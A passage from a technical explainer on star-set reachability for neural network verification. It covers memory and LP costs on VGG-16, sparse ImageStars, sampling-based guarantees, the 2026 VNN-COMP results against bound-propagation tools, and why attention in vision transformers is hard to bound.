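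A convolution is an affine function, so the verifier can compute it exactly and without LPs. It applies the convolution with its bias to the centre and without the bias to each generator. Keeping the data as images, rather than flattening them into lists, also avoids writing the first convolution as an ordinary matrix, which would have 483 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Average pooling is also affine, so the same rule works for it.

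For instance, take a 2-by-2 patch with 2 and 4 + α in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row, where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. A filter has weights 1 and 1 in the top row, −1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a bias of −1. It maps the centre to 2 + 4 − 0 − 1 = 5, and the generator, which has a single 1 in the top right corner, to 1. The output is therefore 5 + α.

Max pooling is harder because the largest value in a block can depend on α. In this patch, 4 + α is the largest when α ≥ −1, and 3 is the largest when α ≤ −1. Exact mode splits the star at α = −1. Approximate mode keeps one star and introduces a new variable β for the maximum, with three inequalities:

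- β ≥ 4 + α
- β ≥ 3
- β ≤ 6

The last inequality bounds β by the highest value that any pixel in the block can reach, which is looser than necessary. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but the rule allows anything up to 6. A slanted bound, β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, would still contain every true value and allow only 3 there. The pooling rule is therefore less precise than the triangle that approximate mode uses for ReLU.

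### What sets the cost

An ImageStar with m generators stores m + 1 images. For a layer output with height h, width w and c channels, at eight bytes per number, the star takes up 8 × (m + 1) × h × w × c bytes. The output of the first convolution in VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 values, so each image in the star takes up 25.7 MB.

| Input values that may change | Size of the input star | Size after the first convolution |
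|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 MB | 51 MB |
| 20 | 25 MB | 540 MB |
| 3,000 | 3.6 GB | 77 GB |
| 150,528 (all) | 181 GB | 3.9 TB |

Every row uses the same network. The star fits easily on a laptop when one input value changes. When all of them change, even before the first ReLU, it needs about 15 times the 256 GB of memory in the largest machine at the 2026 competition.

The parameters are mostly somewhere else in the network:

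| Layer | Parameters | Output values | Memory per generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1,792 | 3,211,264 | 25.7 MB |
| First max pooling | 0 | 802,816 | 6.4 MB |
| Last convolution | 2,359,808 | 100,352 | 0.8 MB |
| First fully connected layer | 102,764,544 | 4,096 | 0.03 MB |

A layer's parameter count is a poor guide to how much space or arithmetic each generator needs. The first fully connected layer has nearly three quarters of the network's parameters, but a generator takes up almost no space there. A generator takes up the most space in the first convolution, which has fewer than 2,000 parameters. The second convolution has about 37,000 parameters but reuses them at every position, so it takes 1.85 billion multiplications per generator, compared with 103 million for the first fully connected layer.

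Unstable neurons also increase memory use, because approximate mode introduces a variable for each one, and each variable needs its own generator. Tran and colleagues calculate that a hundred unstable neurons after the first convolution add 2.4 GB in binary units, or about 2.6 billion bytes. Approximate mode can therefore run out of memory even though it keeps only one star.

In exact mode, k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ stars. Max pooling can split stars further, because each 2-by-2 block has up to four candidates for the maximum. The first pooling layer of VGG-16 has 802,816 blocks, so that layer alone could in theory split one star into up to 4 to the power of 802,816 stars.

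Verification time depends mainly on the LPs. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. At two LPs per neuron and a hundredth of a second per LP, finding all their exact ranges would take 75 hours. The ImageStar method therefore starts with the same quick estimates that relaxed mode uses. It then solves LPs only for neurons that might be unstable, meaning those whose estimated range includes zero, so the time depends on how many of these there are. It treats max pooling in a similar way.

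The 2020 experiments fit this account. Tran and colleagues verified VGG-16 and the slightly deeper VGG-19 on photographs of bell peppers, using input sets with a single generator. They took a photograph, found an altered version that fooled the network, and computed the difference between the two. Each input set contained the images formed by adding a share of that difference to the original, with the share varying by at most 0.0000001 or 0.0000002. Such a set is a very short line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

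On one such photograph, verifying VGG-16 took about a minute in either mode. With half of the attack applied, doubling the length of the segment raised exact mode's time on VGG-19 from 234 to 1,770 seconds. When Tran and colleagues applied 98% of the attack, exact mode found inputs that VGG-19 classified as strawberries, while approximate mode returned "unknown".

Their tests on handwritten digits separate the effect of the input set from that of the network. They darkened about 25 bright pixels per image and let each take any value from zero up to a small fraction of its original brightness. When they tripled this fraction, the time to verify 100 images rose from 103 to 2,462 seconds on their medium network and from 123 to 1,523 seconds on their large one. Verification was therefore faster on the large network when the range was wider. They concluded that every method, including their own,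 scales to large networks only when the input set is small. Bound propagation has since weakened that conclusion, but the 2026 competition gives no reason to revise it for star sets.

Star sets can also fail on much smaller convolutional networks. Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV's approximate mode on 30 instances of OVAL21, a benchmark of small image classifiers. It found violations in ten instances and proved the property for none. Of the other 20, 14 ended in "unknown" and six reached the 900-second limit.

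A video has frames as well as height, width and channels. VolumeStar, NNV's star set for video, stores each generator as a whole clip. If every pixel in every frame may change, doubling the number of frames doubles both the number of generators and the size of each, so the input star takes four times the memory. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, with changes of up to one, two or three brightness levels out of 255. NNV proved seven of the ten clips robust at each setting and returned "unknown" for the other three. The average time was between 35 and 38 seconds. Each proof covers every allowed change to the clip, but ten four-frame clips are weak evidence about ordinary video. A 16-frame clip at the same resolution would need 16 times the memory for its input star.

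### Why no verifier is fast on every network

The general verification problem is NP-complete, so the exponential worst case is not unique to star sets. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In 3SAT, the task is to find true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A network can represent true as 1 and false as 0. It computes "not x" as 1 − x and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" as

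1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Adding up the clauses gives the total number of clauses only if all of them are true. Further ReLUs check that the inputs really are close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether the network reaches the required output has therefore solved the formula.

The difficulty comes from the combinations of active and inactive neurons. When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network is an affine function and can be verified with a single LP. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. By the same reasoning, a network with millions of neurons can be easy to verify when almost all of them are stable over the input set.

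The theorem limits every complete verifier, including bound propagation with branch and bound as well as exact star sets. It does not show that VGG-16, or any other particular network, is hard to verify. It also does not apply to approximate mode, which avoids the exponential search by sometimes returning "unknown".

One benchmark at the 2026 competition uses the theorem's construction to encode 100 random 3SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer and at most about 35,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Half of the formulas have a solution, which the verifier can report as a counterexample. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN solved all 100. So a star-set tool can fail even on a tiny network, and a problem that is NP-complete in general can still be manageable at the sizes people test.

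### Fewer linear programs

Relaxed reachability, which skips some of the LPs, lost nearly all the proofs on ACAS Xu but does better on some other networks. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on 50 instances from small control networks, skipping half of the LPs. It proved 32, the same number as approximate mode, and cut the average time from 0.14 to 0.08 seconds.

They also used the relaxed mode on a small image classifier with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. NNV proved the classifier robust on all 25 test images at every perturbation size they tried. Its time rose from 6 seconds for changes of one brightness level to 35 seconds for eight levels. The DeepPoly method in MathWorks' library also proved robustness on all 25 images, and took about 10 seconds at every size. Leaving out LPs makes a star-set analysis faster, but it still takes longer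 as the input set grows.

The mode does not reduce the number of generators and can increase it, since looser bounds make more neurons look unstable. Faster bounds therefore do not solve the main problem for VGG-16, which is that the star may not fit into memory.

### Storing only the non-zero values

Most values in those large generators are zero. Changing one input value can affect only the outputs whose filters cover it, so after the first convolution the generator has at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 non-zero values out of more than three million. The affected area spreads with each further convolution, but pooling makes the images much smaller along the way.

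*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, takes advantage of this with a sparse ImageStar, which flattens each generator into a column and stores only the non-zero values and their positions. Flattening separates values that were neighbours in the image, but a convolution combines neighbouring values. StarV therefore uses the stored positions to compute where each value would move under the filter, without rebuilding the image. The sparse form represents the same set as the dense one, so it loses no precision.

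On a VGG-16 problem with 20 changed values, the sparse form needed at most 38.91 MB, while the dense form needed 0.59 GB. The dense figure is close to the 0.54 GB that the formula above predicts for the dense star after the first convolution. These figures give a saving of about 15-fold, although the StarV paper reports 18-fold.

Tran and colleagues then let 200 to 3,000 randomly chosen values change in a photograph of corn. Their computer had 126 GB of memory, and each problem had a 12-hour time limit.

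| Values that may change | Variables in the final star | Sparse ImageStar | Dense ImageStar | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 642 s | Out of memory | 744 s |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | Out of memory | 1,355 s |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | Out of memory | Timed out |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The dense star for 200 values should take only about 5 GB after the first convolution, so temporary copies made during the calculation probably used much of the memory.

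The second column shows why these proofs were possible. If each changed value starts as one variable, the whole network added only 158 variables in the first problem and 1,871 in the last. Almost all of the 13.6 million neurons were stable because each value could change by only a thousandth of a brightness level, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so no other image file would fall inside this input set. A wider range would make more neurons unstable, which would increase both time and memory.

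The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of changed values, at about 2.6 seconds per value. If that rate continued, all 150,528 values would take four and a half days.

Sparse storage helps when the dense star is too large for the machine's memory, but the extra bookkeeping can slow down smaller problems. On the largest of three networks that classify digits, where memory was not a problem, StarV took 0.19 seconds in the easiest setting with its dense ImageStar and 0.53 seconds with the faster of its sparse versions.

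Tran and colleagues describe StarV as the only tool that can verify VGG-16 on a local computer with up to 3,000 changed values. In their tests, α,β-CROWN timed out on all four problems, though they ran it on a version of the network rewritten to use only ReLUs. α,β-CROWN's results on the VGG-16 benchmark in a 2026 competition make the claim look less certain, since it ran there on a single cloud machine with a 24 GB graphics card. But the two sets of problems are different, and StarV did not take part in the competition.

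### Sampling in place of a full proof

For networks that are too large for its star-set modes, NNV3 can instead run the network on a sample of inputs and apply conformal inference, a statistical method that turns errors measured on a sample into a bound that holds with a stated probability. The computation this takes depends on how long the network takes to run and on the number of samples and outputs. It doesn't depend on the number of unstable neurons, because the method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

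Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated it on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images. It reads a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, and produces 21,125 outputs that describe possible objects and their positions. A property holds if, for every allowed change, at least one predicted box still identifies the original object with enough confidence.

NNV first looks for a violation by trying random inputs. If it finds none, it trains a simpler model, the surrogate, to imitate the network on the input set. It then runs both on a fresh group of inputs, the calibration set, and measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the network's. It computes the surrogate's reachable set and enlarges it by a margin based on those errors. The result is a star set, which NNV checks against the unsafe region with LPs as usual.

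The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage means that the output for a new input, drawn from the same distribution as the samples, lies in the computed set with a probability of at least 99.9%. An unlucky calibration set could make the margin too small for this to hold, but the probability of that is at most 0.1%, so the confidence in the coverage guarantee is at least 99.9%.

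NNV used 9,230 calibration samples for each property, and a short calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that the margin is the second-largest error among n samples. It covers less than 99.9% of inputs only if at most one of the n samples came from the worst 0.1%. The probability of that is

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 9,230 this comes to 0.000999, just below the permitted 0.001, and no smaller sample is enough. Raising coverage from 99.9% to 99.99% at the same confidence would take about ten times as many samples.

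Tumlin and colleagues picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, each allowing changes of up to one brightness level. NNV reported that all three hold, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each on a graphics processor.

In this mode, the computed set may leave out the outputs of up to one input in a thousand, and any of those outputs could be unsafe. The result is therefore not a proof over all inputs. Unlike NNV's other modes, this one is not sound, even though its results have the same form.

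The missing inputs matter most when someone is looking for them. If the samples come from a uniform distribution and each of the 8,112 values varies independently, the probability that every value lies in the upper half of its range is 2⁻⁸¹¹². Such an input makes the whole picture slightly brighter, but no realistic sample would include one. An attacker can choose one deliberately, and a change in lighting could produce something similar. The guarantee is much better suited to questions about random sensor noise, provided the samples follow the same distribution as the noise.

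TinyYOLO is too large for NNV's sound modes, but a different kind of verifier, α,β-CROWN, can handle it without conformal inference. In 2026, it produced ordinary proofs, which cover every input, for 66 of the competition's 72 YOLO properties.

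## The 2026 verification competition: star-set tools against their rivals

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, run every tool on the same problems and on machines that cost the same to rent. This removes most of the choices developers have when they test their own verifiers, where they pick the networks, the computer and the rival tools. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. Three, NNV, n2v and nnenum, are star-set verifiers, and a fourth, Vibecheck, combines star sets with other methods.

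### Rules

An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Each team picked one of three equally priced Amazon cloud machines. The nnenum team chose the one with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics processor (GPU). The NNV and n2v teams, like most others, chose the one with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

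A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets zero. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the maximum score was 2,400. The extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 instances.

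For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A tool that wrongly claims a proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Overall results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Main method | Score | Solved | Proved | Violations found | Wrong |
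|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several, including star sets | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with bounds | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
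| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | Star sets | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

NNV came fifth, n2v eighth and nnenum eleventh. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, Vibecheck 574, PyRAT 478, NNV 271.3 and n2v 178.

The star-set tools came much closer to the leader, α,β-CROWN, in finding violations than in proving properties. n2v found 88% as many violations but proved only 32% as many properties, and for NNV the figures were 81% and 52%. Both tools can find violations without using star sets. NNV first runs the network on sampled inputs, and n2v follows the network's gradient towards outputs that violate the property. The number of proofs is therefore the better measure of star-set reachability.

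The competition also included SuperSimple, a minimal tool that its author wrote as a baseline. It runs a gradient search and then bound propagation, without branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, nearly as many as n2v.

### Where star-set tools keep up

The next table gives the number of instances each tool solved. A dash means the tool solved none or did not take part.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
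|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 177 | 118 | 183 |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 100 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 52 |
| Malware detection | 150 | 150 | 136 | 60 | 87 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 899 | 805 | 841 |
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 32 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
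| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 105 | 32 | – |
| Destabilised networks (ReluSplitter) | 120 | 120 | 57 | 33 | – |
| Database and video systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 31 | 37 | 22 |
| Stability of a controller (LSNC) | 80 | 80 | 9 | – | – |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 3 | 4 | – |

Star sets do well when few inputs vary or when the inputs vary very little. The taxiing networks have four inputs. The MetaRoom networks have 5,376 inputs and up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre, so the pixels barely change. NNV and n2v each solved 96 of the 100 MetaRoom instances.

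ReluSplitter gives the clearest evidence of what goes wrong elsewhere. The benchmark mixes original networks with versions rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, and some of the networks come from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, NNV solved fewer than half, and nnenum entered but solved none.

Star-set tools can fail to prove many properties even when a network has few inputs. The lattice networks have only two, but each can take any value from −2 to 2, and the largest networks have 67 million parameters. Of the 20 properties that hold, α,β-CROWN proved all 20, CORA 19, NNV eight, nnenum three and n2v none. CORA cuts the input square into smaller squares. Most neurons are stable on a small enough square, and with two inputs, fairly few squares are needed to cover the whole input.

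The LSNC result is weaker evidence against star sets because nearly every tool failed on that benchmark. PyRAT solved eight of the 80 instances, and NeuralSAT solved none.

The scores don't show how much the tools differed in speed. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, all of which hold, PyRAT took at most 2.8 seconds each. nnenum's times ranged from 1 to 78 seconds because the number of pieces differs so much between networks. NNV took at least 19 seconds on each instance and timed out on one.

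### How bound propagation with branch and bound works

α,β-CROWN looks for one linear function of the inputs that is never below the output it wants to bound. It begins at the output and works backwards. At an affine layer it substitutes the layer's formula. At an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, it replaces the neuron's output by a straight line. If the output has a positive coefficient, the line is the slanted side of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). If the coefficient is negative, the line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. When it reaches the inputs, it has

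y ≤ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

If each input may differ from a reference value by at most ε, the maximum of the right-hand side is its value at the reference point plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients aᵢ. Computing it takes a few additions and no LP.

For the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the slanted lines that bound the two ReLUs from above are 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2. Their sum is 2 + x₁, so y is at most 3. An approximate star gives the same bound but needs an LP solver to find it.

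Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust these slopes by gradient steps and keep the tightest bound. The best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangles that uses the same ranges l and u.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each case. The tool then computes a new bound for each case, drops the cases that meet the requirement and splits the rest again. This branch-and-bound procedure makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

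The bound should also account for the split, which is the purpose of the β in the tool's name. Suppose y ≤ L(x) and the current case has z ≥ 0. Then y ≤ L(x) + βz for any β ≥ 0, because βz is not negative. The tool chooses β to minimize the maximum of the right-hand side. For example, let L(x) = −x₁ and z = x₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1. The maximum of L alone is 1. With β = 1 the sum is zero everywhere, which is the correct maximum of L on the half where x₁ ≥ 0. A star-set verifier would instead add z ≥ 0 to the predicate and solve another LP.

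### Why it scales better

Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for a large batch of cases at once. LP solvers work through a long series of dependent steps, which suits CPUs better. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV runs all its star-set methods on CPUs and uses the GPU only for its probabilistic mode.

The other big difference is that bound propagation needs much less memory. It stores one list of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, while a star stores a generator for every input value that may change. If all 150,528 input values of VGG-16 may change, the final bound on one output has 150,528 coefficients, which take up about 1.2 MB at eight bytes each. The input star takes up 181 GB at the same precision. Bound propagation also needs the range of every unstable neuron inside the network, which takes many more backward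 passes, but the tool can run these in batches that fit into memory.

Branch and bound also saves work by refining only the unresolved cases. nnenum has done this since 2021, but it still depends on solving linear programs and runs without a GPU.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck finished second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It combines bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU.

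Wehbe and Bak also belong to the team that entered nnenum, so people with the same expertise in star sets entered both tools. Nnenum is built around star sets, while Vibecheck uses them as one method among several. Vibecheck scored more than four times as much as nnenum. On VGG-16 it solved 16 of the 18 instances and nnenum solved none. Star sets can evidently be part of a leading verifier, but the total scores do not show how much they contribute to Vibecheck, and the GPU solver alone could account for most of the gap.

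The result also makes an established code base less valuable. NNV has been in development since at least 2019, and Vibecheck, a two-month project, overtook it on standard benchmarks. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, despite the risk that code an AI model wrote so quickly would contain errors that make it unsound. It solved all 100 instances built from 3SAT formulas and made no errors on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

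### Wrong answers

Wrong answers include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a false proof. The tool Agate had the most wrong answers, 955. Its developer blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote.

nnenum gave 58 wrong answers, 54 of them on safeNLP, where the penalties reduced its score from 77.9 to 2.9. Without penalties it would have scored about 617 overall and still come eleventh, so its low rank is mainly due to the instances it did not solve. NeuralSAT lost more to penalties, with 86 wrong answers on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench. Without them it would have overtaken PyRAT for third place.

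Having few or no answers marked wrong is weaker evidence of a tool's soundness than it seems. SobolBox, another entrant, reports a property as proved when its sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its author calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned the full 100 points on both the taxiing and lattice benchmarks, and only two of its answers in the regular track were counted as wrong. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 properties of a vision-transformer benchmark as proved, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample.

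Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed such benchmarks mathematically and used them to find several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug in widely used verifiers.

Rounding can cause errors even when the algorithm is right. In an example from slides by the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026), adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice in standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct 2⁵³ + 2. GPUs and ordinary processors may add numbers in different orders, so a bound can come out slightly too low on one of them. LP solvers also round. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

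### Changes since 2025

The 2025 competition had seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports two sets of scores because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. With no tolerance for rounding, NNV scored 796.4 and nnenum 740.3 out of 1,600. With a tolerance of one millionth, NNV fell to 697.3, behind nnenum at 740.8.

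All 16 benchmarks returned in 2026, some with new instances. NNV scored about 1,055 on them, a clear improvement. It solved 177 instances on ACAS Xu, up from 110, and 899 on safeNLP, up from 348. It scored only 95 out of 800 on the eight benchmarks that were new to the regular track, which were harder.

nnenum went backwards. In 2025 it solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances and 976 of the 1,080 on safeNLP, without a single wrong answer. It also solved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances. A star-set tool has therefore succeeded on that benchmark, and the zero in 2026 looks more like a fault in the new version than a limit of the method. The team had changed how nnenum handles convolutions, to save memory.

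### What the ranking measures

Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that specialised tools may beat NNV on particular benchmarks, but say that NNV supports the broadest range of networks, data and properties. Several features of the competition could also make the ranking a poor guide to the method.

The choice of benchmarks is a minor problem. α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on all 17 of the regular benchmarks that its team had no part in proposing, while NNV averaged 59 on them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose the other seven, on which NNV scored 143 out of 700. For some of those seven, the team removed instances that simple bound propagation could already prove, which may have taken out problems that NNV could solve too.

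Hardware matters more. The equal-cost rule is fair to a buyer, who pays for the whole machine whichever part the software uses, but it is less fair as a comparison of algorithms because a star-set tool that solved its LPs on a GPU might do better. n2v has begun to solve LPs in batches, but its results show no benefit so far.

Teams may also tune their tools for each benchmark. The NNV team chooses the reachability mode based on the size of the network and its input. Other teams adjust their settings too, although NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A score therefore reflects the team's effort and experience as well as the method. An engineer with a new network would have to find good settings without a competition team's help.

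NNV's score is harder to interpret because the organisers count positive answers from its probabilistic mode as proofs, although these answers do not cover every input. In 2025 NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved and found no violations, while α,β-CROWN found 29 violations. Sampling could easily miss violations like these. Under the scoring with a tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, a similar benchmark with larger images, and none counted as wrong. If all of these proofs came from the probabilistic mode, leaving them out would reduce NNV's score to about 1,046, just below CORA's.

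The competition has no benchmarks for video, for networks on graphs, or for errors in a network's weights, all of which NNV supports. Weight errors arise, for example, when engineers round the weights to fit a network onto a small chip. Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer of a digit classifier vary by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about as much as rounding to eight bits would change it. NNV proved that the classification of 69 out of 100 images would not change, while an earlier tool, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13.

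α,β-CROWN is broad in other ways. It entered all 30 benchmarks, including transformers, which NNV does not support, and networks with sines and cosines. For a standard ReLU network and a robustness property, the competition is the best evidence available, and it favours α,β-CROWN. For video or uncertain weights, NNV may be the only practical choice, but the evidence there comes from its own developers, who describe their tests as feasibility demonstrations.

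## Vision transformers: the limit on network types

A star-set verifier needs a sound rule for every layer of a network, so one unsupported layer stops the analysis even if the rest are simple.

Tools differ in the rules they include. According to NeVerTools' *Command-line interface*, the star-set package pyNeVer verifies only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. nnenum is also limited to ReLU networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that it gained some support for residual connections only in 2026. Tumlin and colleagues list twelve kinds of layer and six activation functions for NNV3. Most of these limits come from the tools rather than from the star-set method. For example, pyNeVer's developers could add a rule for the sigmoid, because NNV already has one.

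Transformers are harder to verify with stars because they use an operation called attention, which multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. A star cannot represent the product exactly.

### Layer types by difficulty

| Operation | Star-set rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer, convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation | Apply it to the centre and generators | Exact |
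| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling, sign function | Split the star, or enclose the outputs in one star | Exact if split |
| Sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent | Enclose the curve between straight lines | Approximate |
| Product of two uncertain quantities | Enclose the curved surface between planes | Approximate, often loose |
| Softmax | Enclose exponentials and a division | Approximate, often loose |

An exact rule for a function does not guarantee that a tool can verify networks that use it. The sign function returns −1 or 1, so splitting handles it exactly. But at the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v entered a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers built from sign functions and solved none of its 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, but no tool proved any properties.

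For a smooth function, the verifier needs lines that stay above and below the curve. For example, the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), bends downwards for z between 0 and 2, so the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and every tangent lies above it. At z = 1, where the sigmoid is 0.731, the line between the endpoints gives a lower bound of 0.690 and the tangent at z = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.750. A star can store the region between these lines with one new predicate variable and a few inequalities, much as it stores the triangle for ReLU.

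Zonotope tools use a similar rule. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies the zonotope verifier CORA to language models, describes it as a linear approximation plus an interval for the error. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same slope, whereas a star can combine lines of different slopes.

Such enclosures can be precise enough in practice. One competition benchmark joins an image generator to a digit classifier, forming a network with both ReLUs and sigmoids. n2v solved all 72 instances and NNV solved 57, although either tool may have used its probabilistic mode for some of them.

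### How attention works

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. In a vision transformer, a token represents a square patch of the image instead of a piece of text.

An attention head lets each token draw on information from the others. It multiplies each token i by three matrices of trained weights to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes a score for every pair of tokens,

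sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ,

usually divided by a constant. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The output for token i is the weighted average pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + … + pᵢₙvₙ.

A star-set verifier can compute the queries, keys and values exactly because they are affine functions of the input. The attention scores are harder because they are products of queries and keys, which both vary with the input. Multiplying the attention weights by the values causes the same problem. Convolutions don't have this problem because their filters are fixed after training, so the verifier multiplies each uncertain quantity by a known number.

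Shi, Zhang and colleagues used bound propagation to verify transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They call self-attention the most challenging part to verify, and bound its multiplications and divisions with linear functions.

### Why a product does not fit into a star

Suppose that a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t, where t is a predicate variable between −1 and 1. Both quantities are affine functions of t, so a star represents them exactly. Their product is

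ab = (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t²,

which ranges over [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that a and b both lie in [0, 2], so it gives [0, 4]. A better method is to use McCormick bounds, the standard linear bounds on a product. They come from multiplying pairs of quantities that cannot be negative. For instance, a ≥ 0 and 2 − b ≥ 0, so a(2 − b) ≥ 0 and therefore ab ≤ 2a. If w stands for the product, the four bounds are:

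- w ≥ 0
- w ≥ 2a + 2b − 4
- w ≤ 2a
- w ≤ 2b

Substituting for a and b turns both lower bounds into w ≥ 0 and the upper bounds into w ≤ 2 + 2t and w ≤ 2 − 2t. The largest value they allow is 2, at t = 0. Splitting the range at t = 0 reduces this maximum to 1. On the half where t ≥ 0, a lies in [1, 2] and b in [0, 1], and the McCormick bounds for these smaller ranges include w ≤ a + b − 1, which equals 1. By symmetry, the same limit holds on the other half.

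| Method | Range of ab |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] |
| McCormick bounds | [0, 2] |
| McCormick bounds after one split | [0, 1] |
| True range | [0, 1] |

The rule, not the star, causes the error in the range [0, 2]. A verifier could multiply out the brackets, use the fact that t² is never negative, and add the inequality w ≤ 1. This inequality is linear, so it fits into the star's predicate and gives the true range without a split.

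A star also introduces an error that no better rule can remove. Stars are convex, so a star that contains two points also contains the straight line between them. The product w is 0 at both t = −1 and t = 1, so the star must include the point t = 0, w = 0, although the true product at t = 0 is 1. Splitting the range of t into k equal pieces reduces the largest such error to 1/k², which is 0.01 for ten pieces and stays above zero for any finite k.

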